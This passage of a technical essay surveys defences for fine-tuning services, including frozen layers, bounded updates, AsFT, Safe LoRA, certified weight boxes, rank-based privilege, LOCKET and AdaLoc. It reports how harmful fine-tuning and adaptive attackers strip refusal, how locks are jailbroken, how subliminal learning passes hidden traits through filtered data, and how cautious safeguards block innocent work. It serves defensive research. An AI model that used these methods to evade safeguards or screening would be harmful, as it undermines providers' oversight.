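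Even for accidents, 5% is not a safe limit in general. In a file of 100 examples, it means five harmful ones, and the freeze also held at five when all the data was harmful. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, larger files will be a problem. A file of 500 examples with 5% harmful data would contain 25 harmful ones, and the freeze on Llama had already failed at that number in the tests with purely harmful data.

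These limits come from one training method and one harmful dataset, with at most 100 examples. The limits could differ for reinforcement learning, which some providers now sell. Lee and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes freezing layers should report how many harmful examples it takes for the freeze to fail. A provider could use that number to decide how many harmful examples its data screening can let through.

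## Can weight changes be bounded so that behavior is guaranteed?

Training can get around frozen layers by changing the layers that aren't frozen. A bounded update lets every weight change but keeps the finished model inside a region that the provider sets in advance. A guarantee requires proof that every model in the region behaves acceptably, because a customer's training could end at any of them.

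### A limit on distance

The simplest region contains every model within a distance ε of the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved a bound for this kind of limit. They define the safety gap as a model's average loss on a set of safe answers, minus the lowest average loss that any model could reach. Their theorem is

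safety gap after tuning ≤ L × ε + safety gap before tuning

Within the region, the safety loss differs from its original value by at most L times the distance the weights move, where L is a steepness constant.

Suppose the gap starts at 0.05 and ε is 0.1. If L is 2, the gap after tuning is at most 0.25, which is a useful guarantee. The theorem still holds if L is 200, but the bound rises to 20.05, which is too loose to be useful because it would allow the safe answers to become about 500 million times less likely than under the ideal model.

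Chen and colleagues assume that L exists but do not measure it. Measuring it would require finding the worst model in a region with billions of dimensions. Testing a sample of models gives only a lower bound, because an untested model may be worse. A provider that knew the worst model in the region would already have its guarantee without the theorem.

A bound on loss does not bound behavior either. Suppose a model assigns 51% probability to starting its answer with a refusal and 49% to starting with compliance, and always picks the more likely option. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss on the refusal rises by only 0.04, but the model now complies.

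Distance from the original weights is also not a reliable measure of harm. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, one attack removed refusal with an average update of about 0.61 per trained matrix, and another removed it almost as completely with an update of 0.23. A limit set halfway between the two would have excluded the first model and accepted the second.

Chen and colleagues penalized the distance between Llama-2-7B's new and original weights, rather than strictly limiting it. A stronger penalty preserved more of the model's earlier training, but the model learned less of its new task than when they directly penalized worse performance on the earlier data. The earlier training was on Orca, a collection of general tasks such as summarizing and reasoning, so the experiment measured forgetting, not loss of refusal.

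### Safety basins

Experiments with random changes seem more encouraging. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models step by step in random directions and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. They scaled every direction to the size of each layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 changed a layer by 10% of its size.

All four models kept refusing harmful requests when their weights stayed close to the original. Beyond a certain distance, refusal collapsed almost at once, although the models still wrote fluently. Peng and colleagues call the flat region around the original weights a safety basin. Performance on ordinary tasks declined gradually from the start.

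A provider cannot safely use the width of the basin as its distance limit, because that width was measured in random directions and training does not move a model in a random direction. Peng and colleagues note that the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is √(2/πn), which for 7 billion weights is about 0.00001. If refusal depended on a single direction, a random step would typically move the model along it only about a hundred-thousandth as far as a step of the same size straight along it. The difference would be smaller if refusal depends on more than one direction, as it probably does, but a random test would still miss most of the danger.

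Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared two directions that are not random. The alignment direction runs from a model's weights before safety training to its weights afterwards. The harmful direction is the change produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table shows how far each model could move before it became unsafe:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
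|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues therefore describe the basin as narrow. Even the figures in the third column are not safe distances, because they come from ordinary harmful training and an attacker might find a worse direction.

### Limiting the direction

AsFT, the method that Yang and colleagues built on this result, splits each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, and discourages the second part. Training minimizes

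task loss + λ × (size of the part at right angles)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, using files of 1,000 examples. When 10% of the file was harmful, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 17.6% of malicious requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with AsFT. When 20% was harmful, the figures were 46.8% and 6.0%. Accuracy on the news task changed by at most one point in these two tests.

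This is a good result against contaminated data, but AsFT sets no hard limit on weight changes. With λ at 1, a sideways change of size 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, and training will still make that change if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.25. A customer who chooses the data can influence how much the task loss falls.

There is also some doubt about which part of an update is dangerous. Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing the part along the main alignment directions reduced both harm and useful learning. When Yang and colleagues penalized updates along the alignment direction, the models stayed as harmful as before. Timing may explain the difference. Ponkshe and colleagues cut the update after training, whereas an optimizer penalized during training can still reach harmful behavior in another way.

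### Repairing an update afterwards

A provider can also leave training unrestricted and correct the result afterward. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) projects a finished adapter onto a set of directions derived from the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned versions, which removes any part of the adapter that lies outside those directions.

Lee and colleagues, who also ran the freezing experiments, tested a simpler repair. They used singular value decomposition to find and remove the two largest directions in each matrix's update. On four models whose refusal had been destroyed by short fine-tuning runs, this restored refusal to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never raised it above 26%, though those directions also accounted for less of the update.

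The repair also worked on other tests of harmful requests. On average over 12 runs, the original models refused 88% of requests in the HarmBench collection. They refused 0.3% after the attack and 81% after the repair. The repaired models rarely refused harmless requests.

Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, even though they were not designed to defeat it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate. It recovered 74% when the adapter covered seven matrices per layer instead of four, and 35% when training ran for eight epochs instead of three.

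The repair failed against an adaptive attacker. Refusal on Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0%, and Llama Guard rated 94% to 98% of the answers unsafe. Lee and colleagues also tested a projection in the style of Safe LoRA. It worked better than shrinking the whole update by a comparable amount against ordinary attacks, but no better against two adaptive attackers, so the choice of directions no longer helped.

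A provider would still benefit from a warning that the repair had failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector from the singular values of 75 harmless Llama adapters and set it to raise a false alarm on about 5% of such adapters. It caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and 10 of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

Removing more directions worked better on files that mixed harmful and legitimate examples. Removing the four largest restored refusal to at least 98% in all nine runs. However, the smallest number that worked depended on the share of harmful data, which the provider wouldn't know, and the singular values did not reveal it. Even when only that many were removed, the models kept 98% of their improvement in loss but only 28% of their improvement in matching the wording of the reference answers.

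### Weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting weights alone cannot preserve safety. Their argument concerns a single layer with weights W and input h. Leaving aside the activation function, a small change in both alters the output by about

W × Δh + ΔW × h

Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight W. If W is 3 and h is 1, the output is 3. If training leaves W unchanged but alters earlier layers so that h becomes 2, the output becomes 6. A tight limit on changes to this layer's weights would not have prevented that.

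The argument is right about one layer, but it does not rule out a limit on the whole model. For the same text, h can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed. Limiting the changes to those weights therefore limits Δh, although someone has to calculate by how much.

Their own method restricts both quantities. It blocks weight changes that would alter a layer's response to recorded harmful requests and penalizes changes in internal features that seem to be involved in refusal. On Llama-2-7B, averaged over three tasks, models tuned this way gave harmful answers to 10.8% of malicious requests, compared with 18.9% for AsFT and 52.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. In another test, where half of the training examples were harmful, the rates were 30.8%, 45.8% and 82.0%, respectively.

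Peng, Zhang and colleagues see needing access to a model's internals as a limitation, but a host has that access. The more serious problem is that 30.8% is far from a guarantee. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, mainly on openly harmful requests, and left more advanced attacks to future work.

### Certifying a whole region

Guaranteeing behavior requires a calculation that tracks every allowed weight change through the entire model. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for small networks.

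They begin by defining the goal. Let φ be a failure score for one example, such as 0 if the model answers correctly and 1 if it does not. A training method is δ-safe if, for every possible training dataset,

average φ of the updated model ≤ δ

The average is taken over a task that the provider wants to protect. If δ is 0.1, the model has to stay at least 90% accurate on that task, whatever the customer trains it on. A method that never changes the model is δ-safe if the original model meets the target, so a practical method also has to let the model learn.

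A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weights that contains the original model and in which every model meets the target. Finding the largest such region is not feasible. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for a large box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a box around the original weights.
2. For each test example, calculate the lowest and highest score that any model in the box could give each label. If the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for every other label, all models in the box classify that example correctly.
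3. Count the examples that pass. Their share is a minimum accuracy on the test examples for every model in the box.
4. Widen the box where possible and shrink it where the minimum falls too low, then check the finished box again.
5. During the customer's training, move any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit. If a weight may range from 0.9 to 1.1 and training proposes 1.3, the software sets it to 1.1.

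The fifth step is a projection, which takes little enough computation to run after every update. The guarantee does not depend on the customer's data, loss function or training method, so it would suit services that accept a customer's own reward code. In computer security terms, permission to change certain weights within certain limits would come with a proven limit on authority, at least for the protected task.

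### Why depth makes the bounds loose

The second step relies on interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Take an input of 2 and a chain of layers that each multiply by one weight, where every weight may be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. After one layer the output is between 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. The range then widens with every layer:

| Layers | Lowest output | Highest output |
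|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 5.19 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 42.2 |

If any output above 1.5 counts as correct, the box guarantees a correct answer with one layer but not with five. To keep the output of ten layers between 1.8 and 2.2, each weight would have to stay within about 1% of its original value.

In this chain, the widening is real, because some model in the box reaches each end of the range. In a network with branches, interval arithmetic also includes values that no model can reach. Suppose a value h is between 1.8 and 2.2, and a later layer computes h − h, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of h as unrelated and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4.

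Both effects grow with the size of the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep network the early layers may be practically frozen, because even a small range there spreads through every later layer. The last layers would keep more freedom. A box for a 32-layer chat model could therefore be valid but too small for a customer to train anything useful.

### Does the guarantee cover every model in the box?

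The minimum accuracy from the third step applies to a sample of test examples, whereas the target concerns the whole protected task. To allow for the difference, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For failure scores between 0 and 1, the sample has to satisfy

measured failure rate ≤ δ − √[ln(1/β) / 2N]

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, the provider has to measure at most 6.1%.

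This formula is valid for one model chosen without looking at the sample. Searching for a model that does well on the sample breaks that condition. If 1,000 people guess every answer on a ten-question true-or-false test, one of them will probably get full marks, but that person is no better than the others at answering new questions.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state the correction for a single updated model and examples held out from training. But their algorithm uses the same data to train the original model and to determine the box. A provider who followed the algorithm as written could not justify claiming 95% confidence even for one updated model, let alone for every model in the box.

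The gap looks repairable because the worst-case score for each example depends on the box, not on which model the customer ends up with. If a provider fixed the box first and then calculated these scores on 1,000 fresh examples, the same correction of 0.039 would cover all the models in the box at once. One of the experiments saved ten boxes per run. Choosing among that many would raise the correction to about 0.051 if the provider divided β equally among them.

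### What the experiments certified

The main experiments used image classifiers. In one, a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learned handwritten digits two at a time and had to distinguish all the digits it had seen. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues computed the box without regard to the second pair of digits, the network reached only 20% accuracy on that pair.

Accuracy rose to 73% when they used data from the second pair to decide which weights needed room to change and froze 82.5% of the weights. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points over 15 runs. A provider could do the same with the customer's uploaded file without weakening the guarantee, as long as it certified the finished box on separate examples.

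The extra computation was modest at this scale. Learning two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

In two further experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used fixed language models only to turn text into lists of numbers. They trained a single linear layer on these numbers to recognize hate speech or to label reviews as negative, neutral or positive. They obtained useful minimum accuracies for that layer alone while customizing it for new datasets or languages.

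All of these systems are classifiers that choose among a few labels. A chat model picks each word of its answer from a vocabulary of many thousands. A proof that it will refuse would have to cover all of those choices, through dozens of layers for every word, which is far more than the experiments covered.

### Failures too rare to affect an average

Even a perfect certificate for a chat model could miss the failures that matter most. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help building a weapon, and the tuned model answers all of them but makes no other mistakes. Its average failure rate is 0.001%, so it would meet a limit of 10% or even 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of including at least one request for weapons help.

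The provider could protect a separate set that contains only harmful requests, but a limit of 1% on this set would still allow the model to answer every request of a type that makes up 1% of it. The provider could instead require every model in the box to refuse each request on a fixed list. This needs no sampling correction, but it would not guarantee refusal of a request worded differently.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures how much fine-tuning raises the loss on each of a set of safe answers, because an average can hide large rises on a few of them. If the loss rises by 5 on 1% of the answers and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.05. But each answer in that 1% becomes about 148 times less likely, so the model has probably stopped giving those answers.

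They replace the average with a chance constraint, which limits how many examples may get noticeably worse:

share of examples whose loss rises by more than τ ≤ α

The paper's main experiments use a τ of 0.1, an α of 5% and a safety set of 5,000 examples. The constraint alone would allow 250 of them to get worse by any amount, and it would also allow the case in the previous paragraph.

The version they use in training is stricter. A count of failures has no useful gradient, so they substitute a sloping function that is never below the count. With their settings, the condition becomes

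average of 10 × max(rise in loss, 0) ≤ 0.05

or an average rise of at most 0.005, where improvements on some examples cannot make up for losses on others. This would reject the earlier case. It is still an average, however, and it would let five of the 5,000 examples get worse by 5 each.

At each training step, the software checks whether the customer's update would break this condition and, if so, makes the smallest correction that restores it. In theory, training then never leaves the allowed region. This requires exact gradients over the whole safety set, but in practice the software estimates them from small batches, so training can overstep the limit. The guarantee also covers only the examples in the safety set.

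Entesari and Fazlyab compared their method with AsFT and Safe LoRA on training files in which half of the examples were harmful. The table shows their results for school mathematics. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, and the second is the percentage of mathematics problems solved:

| Training method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
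|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 35.0 / 17.0 | 54.6 / 25.0 | 78.6 / 17.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7 / 63.3 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 89.4 / 35.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8 / 13.5 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 77.8 / 17.3 |
| AsFT | 34.8 / 13.8 | 52.9 / 23.5 | 79.6 / 20.5 |
| Chance constraint | 36.0 / 26.7 | 54.8 / 32.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

All three defenses kept harm close to its starting level. Models trained with Safe LoRA or AsFT learned almost no mathematics, while those trained with the chance constraint improved somewhat. But with the chance constraint, the smallest model reached less than half the accuracy it reached with ordinary fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 11 points over three runs.

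The starting levels of harm were also very high. Entesari and Fazlyab first put each model through their own safety training, after which Llama gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the harmful requests, up from 55.3% for the public version. Keeping harm at that level is much easier than preserving the behavior of a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests.

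## Can a provider withhold abilities from some customers of one model?

Restricted adapters, frozen layers and bounded updates all limit the changes a customer can make to a model. A provider could instead limit what the customized model can do. For example, a school's chatbot doesn't need advanced chemistry, but a chemical company's might, and both could run on the same model. A separate model for every combination of abilities would be expensive, since eight optional abilities give 256 combinations. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep one model and change only how it runs for each customer.

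### Cutting the computation a request can use

Rauba and colleagues call a model with this kind of control a least-privilege language model. Lowering the privilege for a request makes the model itself weaker for that request, whereas a filter blocks some of the model's answers. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its text or the customer's role. An allocator turns these signals into a privilege level g, and an enforcer adjusts the weights to match. The full weights stay on the server, so the next request can run at a different level.

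Their enforcer replaces a weight matrix with a product of two matrices. LoRA also uses such a product, but adds it to the original matrix:

W(g) = B_g A_g

B_g is the first g columns of B, and A_g is the first g rows of A. At the highest level, their product closely matches the original matrix. Each step down drops one column of B and one row of A, so W(g) has rank at most g.

Suppose B has the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), and A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). At g = 2, the first output is twice the sum of the two inputs, and the second is their difference. At g = 1, the second output is always 0:

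| Input | Output at g = 2 | Output at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (8, 2) | (8, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (8, −2) | (8, 0) |

At g = 1 the two inputs look the same, so a task that depends on their difference fails unless later layers get the information another way. In a transformer, later layers may get it through the residual stream, which carries each layer's input past that layer. Rauba and colleagues accept that reducing the rank in one layer may not remove an ability entirely.

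Dropping columns from an ordinary finished model damages it badly and unpredictably. The remedy was to fine-tune B and A, training at each step on the full rank and on one randomly chosen lower rank. The models then got worse at predicting text only gradually as the rank fell.

### Puzzles, chemistry and biology

The first tests used simple puzzles, such as whether a string of brackets balances or whether one string contains another. The table shows accuracy and the average rank used:

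| Model and puzzle | Full rank | Lowest rank | Rank raised when the model is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, brackets | 99% at 2,048 | 87% at 128 | 90% at 240 |
| Pythia-1B, substrings | 100% at 2,048 | 76% at 128 | 89% at 291 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, comparing lengths | 99% at 896 | 71% at 56 | 90% at 223 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, substrings | 100% at 896 | 78% at 56 | 90% at 178 |

In the last column, the allocator starts at the lowest rank and raises it as long as the probability of the model's top answer is too low. Easy puzzles stay at a low rank, and hard ones get a higher one.

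This saves computation, but it is a poor rule for security, because a customer who asks a harder question about a forbidden subject would get more privilege. A provider would have to base the allocator on what the customer is permitted to do. The framework allows this, but the allocator in the experiments used only the prompt.

A second set of tests tried to suppress whole subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most cuts to a single matrix made no clear difference to any subject, while a few lowered accuracy on particular ones. Rauba and colleagues then searched for combinations of up to nine cuts with the highest

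accuracy on subjects to keep − 2 × accuracy on subjects to suppress − penalty

The search applied a penalty whenever a subject meant to be preserved lost more than one percentage point. The paper reports that the search could suppress chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, without harming the other subjects. It shows the size of the drops only in charts.

The result is promising for such a light method, but it comes from multiple-choice questions and a very small model. A model that scores lower on an exam may still be able to help with a dangerous procedure. The tests also didn't measure whether the weakened models still refuse harmful requests, which is a concern because Wei and colleagues made Llama-2 stop refusing by deleting less than 3% of its weights.

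Another experiment tested whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. Rauba and colleagues instructed Pythia-1B to ignore the bracket puzzles and write a poem about the moon. At ranks of 512 and above, the model followed the instruction, but a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from its internal states. At ranks of 64 and below, the classifier did little better than chance. This is good evidence that lowering the rank removed something that the instruction had only hidden. It is weaker evidence that the ability was permanently gone, because the classifier used only the last layer and could detect only linear patterns.

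### Could a customer train the ability back?

Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompting or further fine-tuning may recover a suppressed ability. The warning about prompting seems to conflict with their appendix, where they argue that repeated queries cannot recover an ability unless the allocator raises the privilege level. The warning about fine-tuning matters more for a customization service.

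Adding a rank-r adapter to a matrix cut to rank g can produce a matrix of rank g + r. In the small example, a rank-1 adapter made from the missing column (0, 1) and the missing row (1, −1) restores the original matrix exactly. A real customer doesn't know the missing columns, but the optimizer only has to find some change that brings back the answers the customer wants.

Fine-tuning can restore a withheld ability much more easily if the knowledge survives in other layers, because eliciting an ability takes far less training than teaching it. Rauba and colleagues ran no fine-tuning attack, so their results don't settle whether the chemistry knowledge survives or is gone.

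### Refusal adapters for locked features

A provider can also leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse certain customers' requests to use it. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes such a system for companies that want to sell features like mathematics or programming separately. The paper suggests the system could also keep medical or legal advice locked until a customer has regulatory approval.

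Earlier systems trained a model to be useful only when the prompt contained a password. But customers can share a password, just as a program can pass on any right that is only a string of bits. Locket instead checks the client's account, as an access control list would, and attaches an adapter for each feature the client is not allowed to use. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for one feature. While training an adapter, Locket looks for small changes to the model's internal states that would make the model answer anyway, then trains the adapter to refuse despite them.

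Several refusal adapters added together can make a model refuse everything. He and colleagues therefore limit the strength of the combined adapter in each layer, where strength means the most it can stretch any input:

limit = τ × strength of the strongest single adapter

If two adapters have strengths of 2 and 3 and act in the same direction, their sum has a strength of 5. With τ = 0.8 the limit is 2.4, so the software multiplies the sum by 0.48.

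The table shows scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one feature locked at a time. Mathematics and general knowledge are percentages of correct answers, and the other two rows measure overlap with a reference text:

| Feature tested | Nothing locked | Mathematics locked | Database queries locked | Summaries locked | General knowledge locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
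| Database queries | 88 | 92 | 0 | 93 | 89 |
| Summaries | 32 | 34 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| General knowledge | 67 | 64 | 71 | 68 | 0 |

The model scored zero on every locked feature, and its scores on most of the others barely changed. The largest drop in an unlocked feature was in mathematics when general knowledge was locked, because the general knowledge test contains mathematics questions. A provider that sells features separately has to define the boundaries between them, although the model's training data isn't divided that way.

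Locket's threat model covers clients who can only send prompts, though the strongest attacker can prepare those prompts on a private copy of the locked model. In the Locket paper's tests, the most effective of four automated attacks got past password locks in 68% to 97% of attempts, but past Locket in 3% to 5%. An attempt counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

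The system worked less well when more features were locked. With seven locked in DeepSeek-7B-Math, the model still answered 10% of law questions correctly, compared with 35% originally. Its score in philosophy, which was not locked, fell from 49% to 34%. He and colleagues reject separate models because the number of combinations of locked features grows too fast, but they tuned τ separately for each combination, which brings back part of the same problem.

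Locket also violates the principle of fail-safe defaults. The base model has every feature enabled, and each adapter disables one, so a client gets full access to any feature for which the provider has not trained an adapter. If the server fails to attach an adapter, the client also gets the feature that adapter was meant to disable.

He and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning from their threat model. They note that earlier studies unlocked password-protected features by retraining the model, but say their own clients cannot do this because they have no access to the weights. A customization interface would remove that protection. A provider could train the customer's adapter with the locks off and attach the locks only when the model answers requests, so that the optimizer cannot cancel them directly. That might help, but a customer could still train the model to comply more readily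 in general, and nobody has tested whether the locks would hold.

### A key made of weights

AdaLoc addresses the opposite threat, in which the attacker already has a copy of the model. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker can inspect every weight in this copy, fine-tune it and add adapters. The copy lacks only the key, which is about 5% of the model's weights. They assume that secure hardware protects the key.

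The software finds the neurons whose absolute weights have the largest sums and uses their weights as the key. Setting those weights to zero locks the model, and restoring them unlocks it. All later fine-tuning changes only the key, so the owner can update a customer's model by sending new values for those weights. The rest of the model remains useless without them.

The table shows the accuracy of image classifiers, in percent:

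| Dataset | With the key | Without the key | Without the key, after the attacker's fine-tuning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.6 | 10.0 | 28.3 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 10.0 | 26.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.9 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1 |

Three older locking methods failed after the owner fine-tuned the model for a new task. The models still scored 76% to 93% on these datasets without the keys.

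A better attack on the locked model could probably reach much higher accuracy than the fourth column shows. The attacker had up to 20% of the data, which for Fashion-MNIST means as many as 12,000 labeled images. Training a simple classifier from scratch on that many images normally gives an accuracy well above 28%.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that removing the key makes a model unusable. They show that zeroing the largest 5% of weights in each of L layers reduces an upper limit on how much the outputs vary to at most 0.95^L times its original value, or about 0.19 times for 32 layers. But a classifier picks the label with the highest score, and shrinking all the scores equally does not change which is highest, so the case for the lock depends on the experiments.

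AdaLoc is a poor fit for least privilege because it locks the whole model, so a customer gets either every ability or none, depending on whether they have the key. Confining updates to the key also does little to limit what training can change. Training only the key brought ResNet-152 to 88.9% on CIFAR-100, slightly above full fine-tuning, while training a random 5% of neurons brought it to only 28.6%. The key contains some of the model's most influential weights, and in a model with 8 billion weights it would be over 100 times larger than a rank-1 adapter.

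### A theoretical limit, and how far it reaches

The failures so far could be faults of particular designs. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, proved that one kind of least privilege is impossible however clever the design. Their setting reverses the usual roles, because the user withholds information from the provider. A user wants a service to judge something about a photo, such as whether the person is smiling, without learning anything else. The user's software therefore sends a set of numbers computed from the photo, called a representation. The proof rests on four premises:

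1. The representation Z depends only on the user's data X, and the service uses Z to predict a label Y.
2. X and Y each have a finite number of possible values, and at least two.
3. Every label has some chance of being right for every input. People may disagree about whether a face is smiling, for example.
4. Every other attribute of the data counts as sensitive, and the observer guesses it as well as anyone could.

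Some leakage is unavoidable, because the service has to learn the label and can draw conclusions from it. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and count only what Z adds to it. A representation satisfies least privilege at level γ if, for every attribute S,

chance of guessing S from Z and Y ≤ 2^γ × chance of guessing S from Y alone

Usefulness, on a matching scale, is log₂ of the ratio of the accuracy with Z to the accuracy of the best blind guess. The theorem is that usefulness cannot exceed γ.

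Suppose half of all photos show a smile, and the representation lets the service tell whether a photo shows one 90% of the time instead of 50%. The representation's usefulness is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85. No design can then guarantee, for every attribute, that the service's chance of guessing it rises by a factor of less than 1.8.

The proof has two main steps. Z can carry information about the label only by carrying information about the photo, so its usefulness cannot exceed its worst-case leakage about the photo. By the third premise, knowing the label does not rule out any photo, so the worst-case leakage is just as large for an observer who already knows the label.

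The limit disappears if the data fully determines the label. For example, a website that needs to know whether a user is over 18 can receive only that fact, computed from the date of birth.

In experiments with face photos and 12 attributes, Stadler and colleagues found that every useful representation leaked at least one other attribute to a degree that exceeded the representation's usefulness. When they trained a model to hide the attribute that leaked most, a different attribute became the one that leaked most.

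The theorem does not apply directly to a chat model. It concerns information in the user's own data, which the customer of a chat model already has. The provider wants to withhold knowledge stored in the weights, which the proof does not cover. One could let X stand for the model and Z for the service the customer gets, but the fourth premise would still be too demanding. A provider wants to withhold a few abilities, such as virology, and can tolerate leaking many harmless facts about the model. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of sensitive attributes might allow a better trade-off. The theorem therefore does not rule out withholding chemistry from a school.

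Fundamental leakage, where a permitted answer already contains the harmful information, is the more useful idea for chat models. If a service tells nurses which drugs are dangerous together, a poisoner can use the same answer. No control over the weights can block the poisoner's use while keeping the nurses', so the provider can only decide who may ask.

### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic already sells access to one model with different abilities for different customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products in June that share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed requests on some topics to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The current versions keep this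 division. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programs for the life sciences and cybersecurity.

The June arrangement resembles the design of Rauba and colleagues, but with only two privilege levels. The safeguards decide which level a request gets, and sending the request to the corresponding model enforces that level. A request that goes to Opus 4.8 cannot use the stronger model's abilities. However, any request the safeguards fail to recognize goes to the stronger model.

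Fable 5's safeguards have made both kinds of error. Someone found a way around them, which led to US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. The safeguards also stopped harmless work. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had set them cautiously and that they would block some innocent requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology.

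Withholding an ability can also reduce performance on unrelated tasks. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

He and colleagues dismiss such filters because a provider would need classifiers for many combinations of features. That objection seems weak, because a provider could train one classifier per topic and run only those that apply to a given customer, much as Locket trains one adapter per feature.

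A separate classifier has an advantage over a refusal adapter for a customization service, because a customer's training job changes the model's weights but not the classifier's. A provider can also loosen the classifier's rules for every customer without retraining their adapters. Anthropic, for example, could loosen its biology rules within two months of launch.

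## What must the provider check besides the weights?

Complete mediation requires the provider to check every access, not just changes to the weights. Customers of a customization service also upload training data, receive metrics while training runs, send requests to the finished model and sometimes combine one customization with another.

### Training data

The training file contains whatever a customer wants the model to learn. Microsoft's software searches this file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts, according to the company's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Customers cannot change the thresholds. If a file fails, the customer gets a message listing the categories and pays nothing.

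A filter of this kind looks for harmful content in each example, so it finds nothing if no single example contains any. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, is a clear example. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest without showing it the instruction. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named owls.

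*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original team got this result reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but less consistently with open-weight models.

The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named cats as its favorite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter. A rank-256 adapter trained on 10,000 lists barely picked up the preference, but it picked it up strongly when the researchers added a penalty that kept the adapter's weights small.

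Two limits that a provider might place on an update, a small adapter and a penalty on the update's size, can therefore make this leak worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favors simple solutions, and a general liking for cats may be a simpler change than memorizing thousands of lists. For each rank, they chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank and found the strongest transfer at middle ranks, so a provider that fixes the learning rate may see less of the effect in its smallest adapters.

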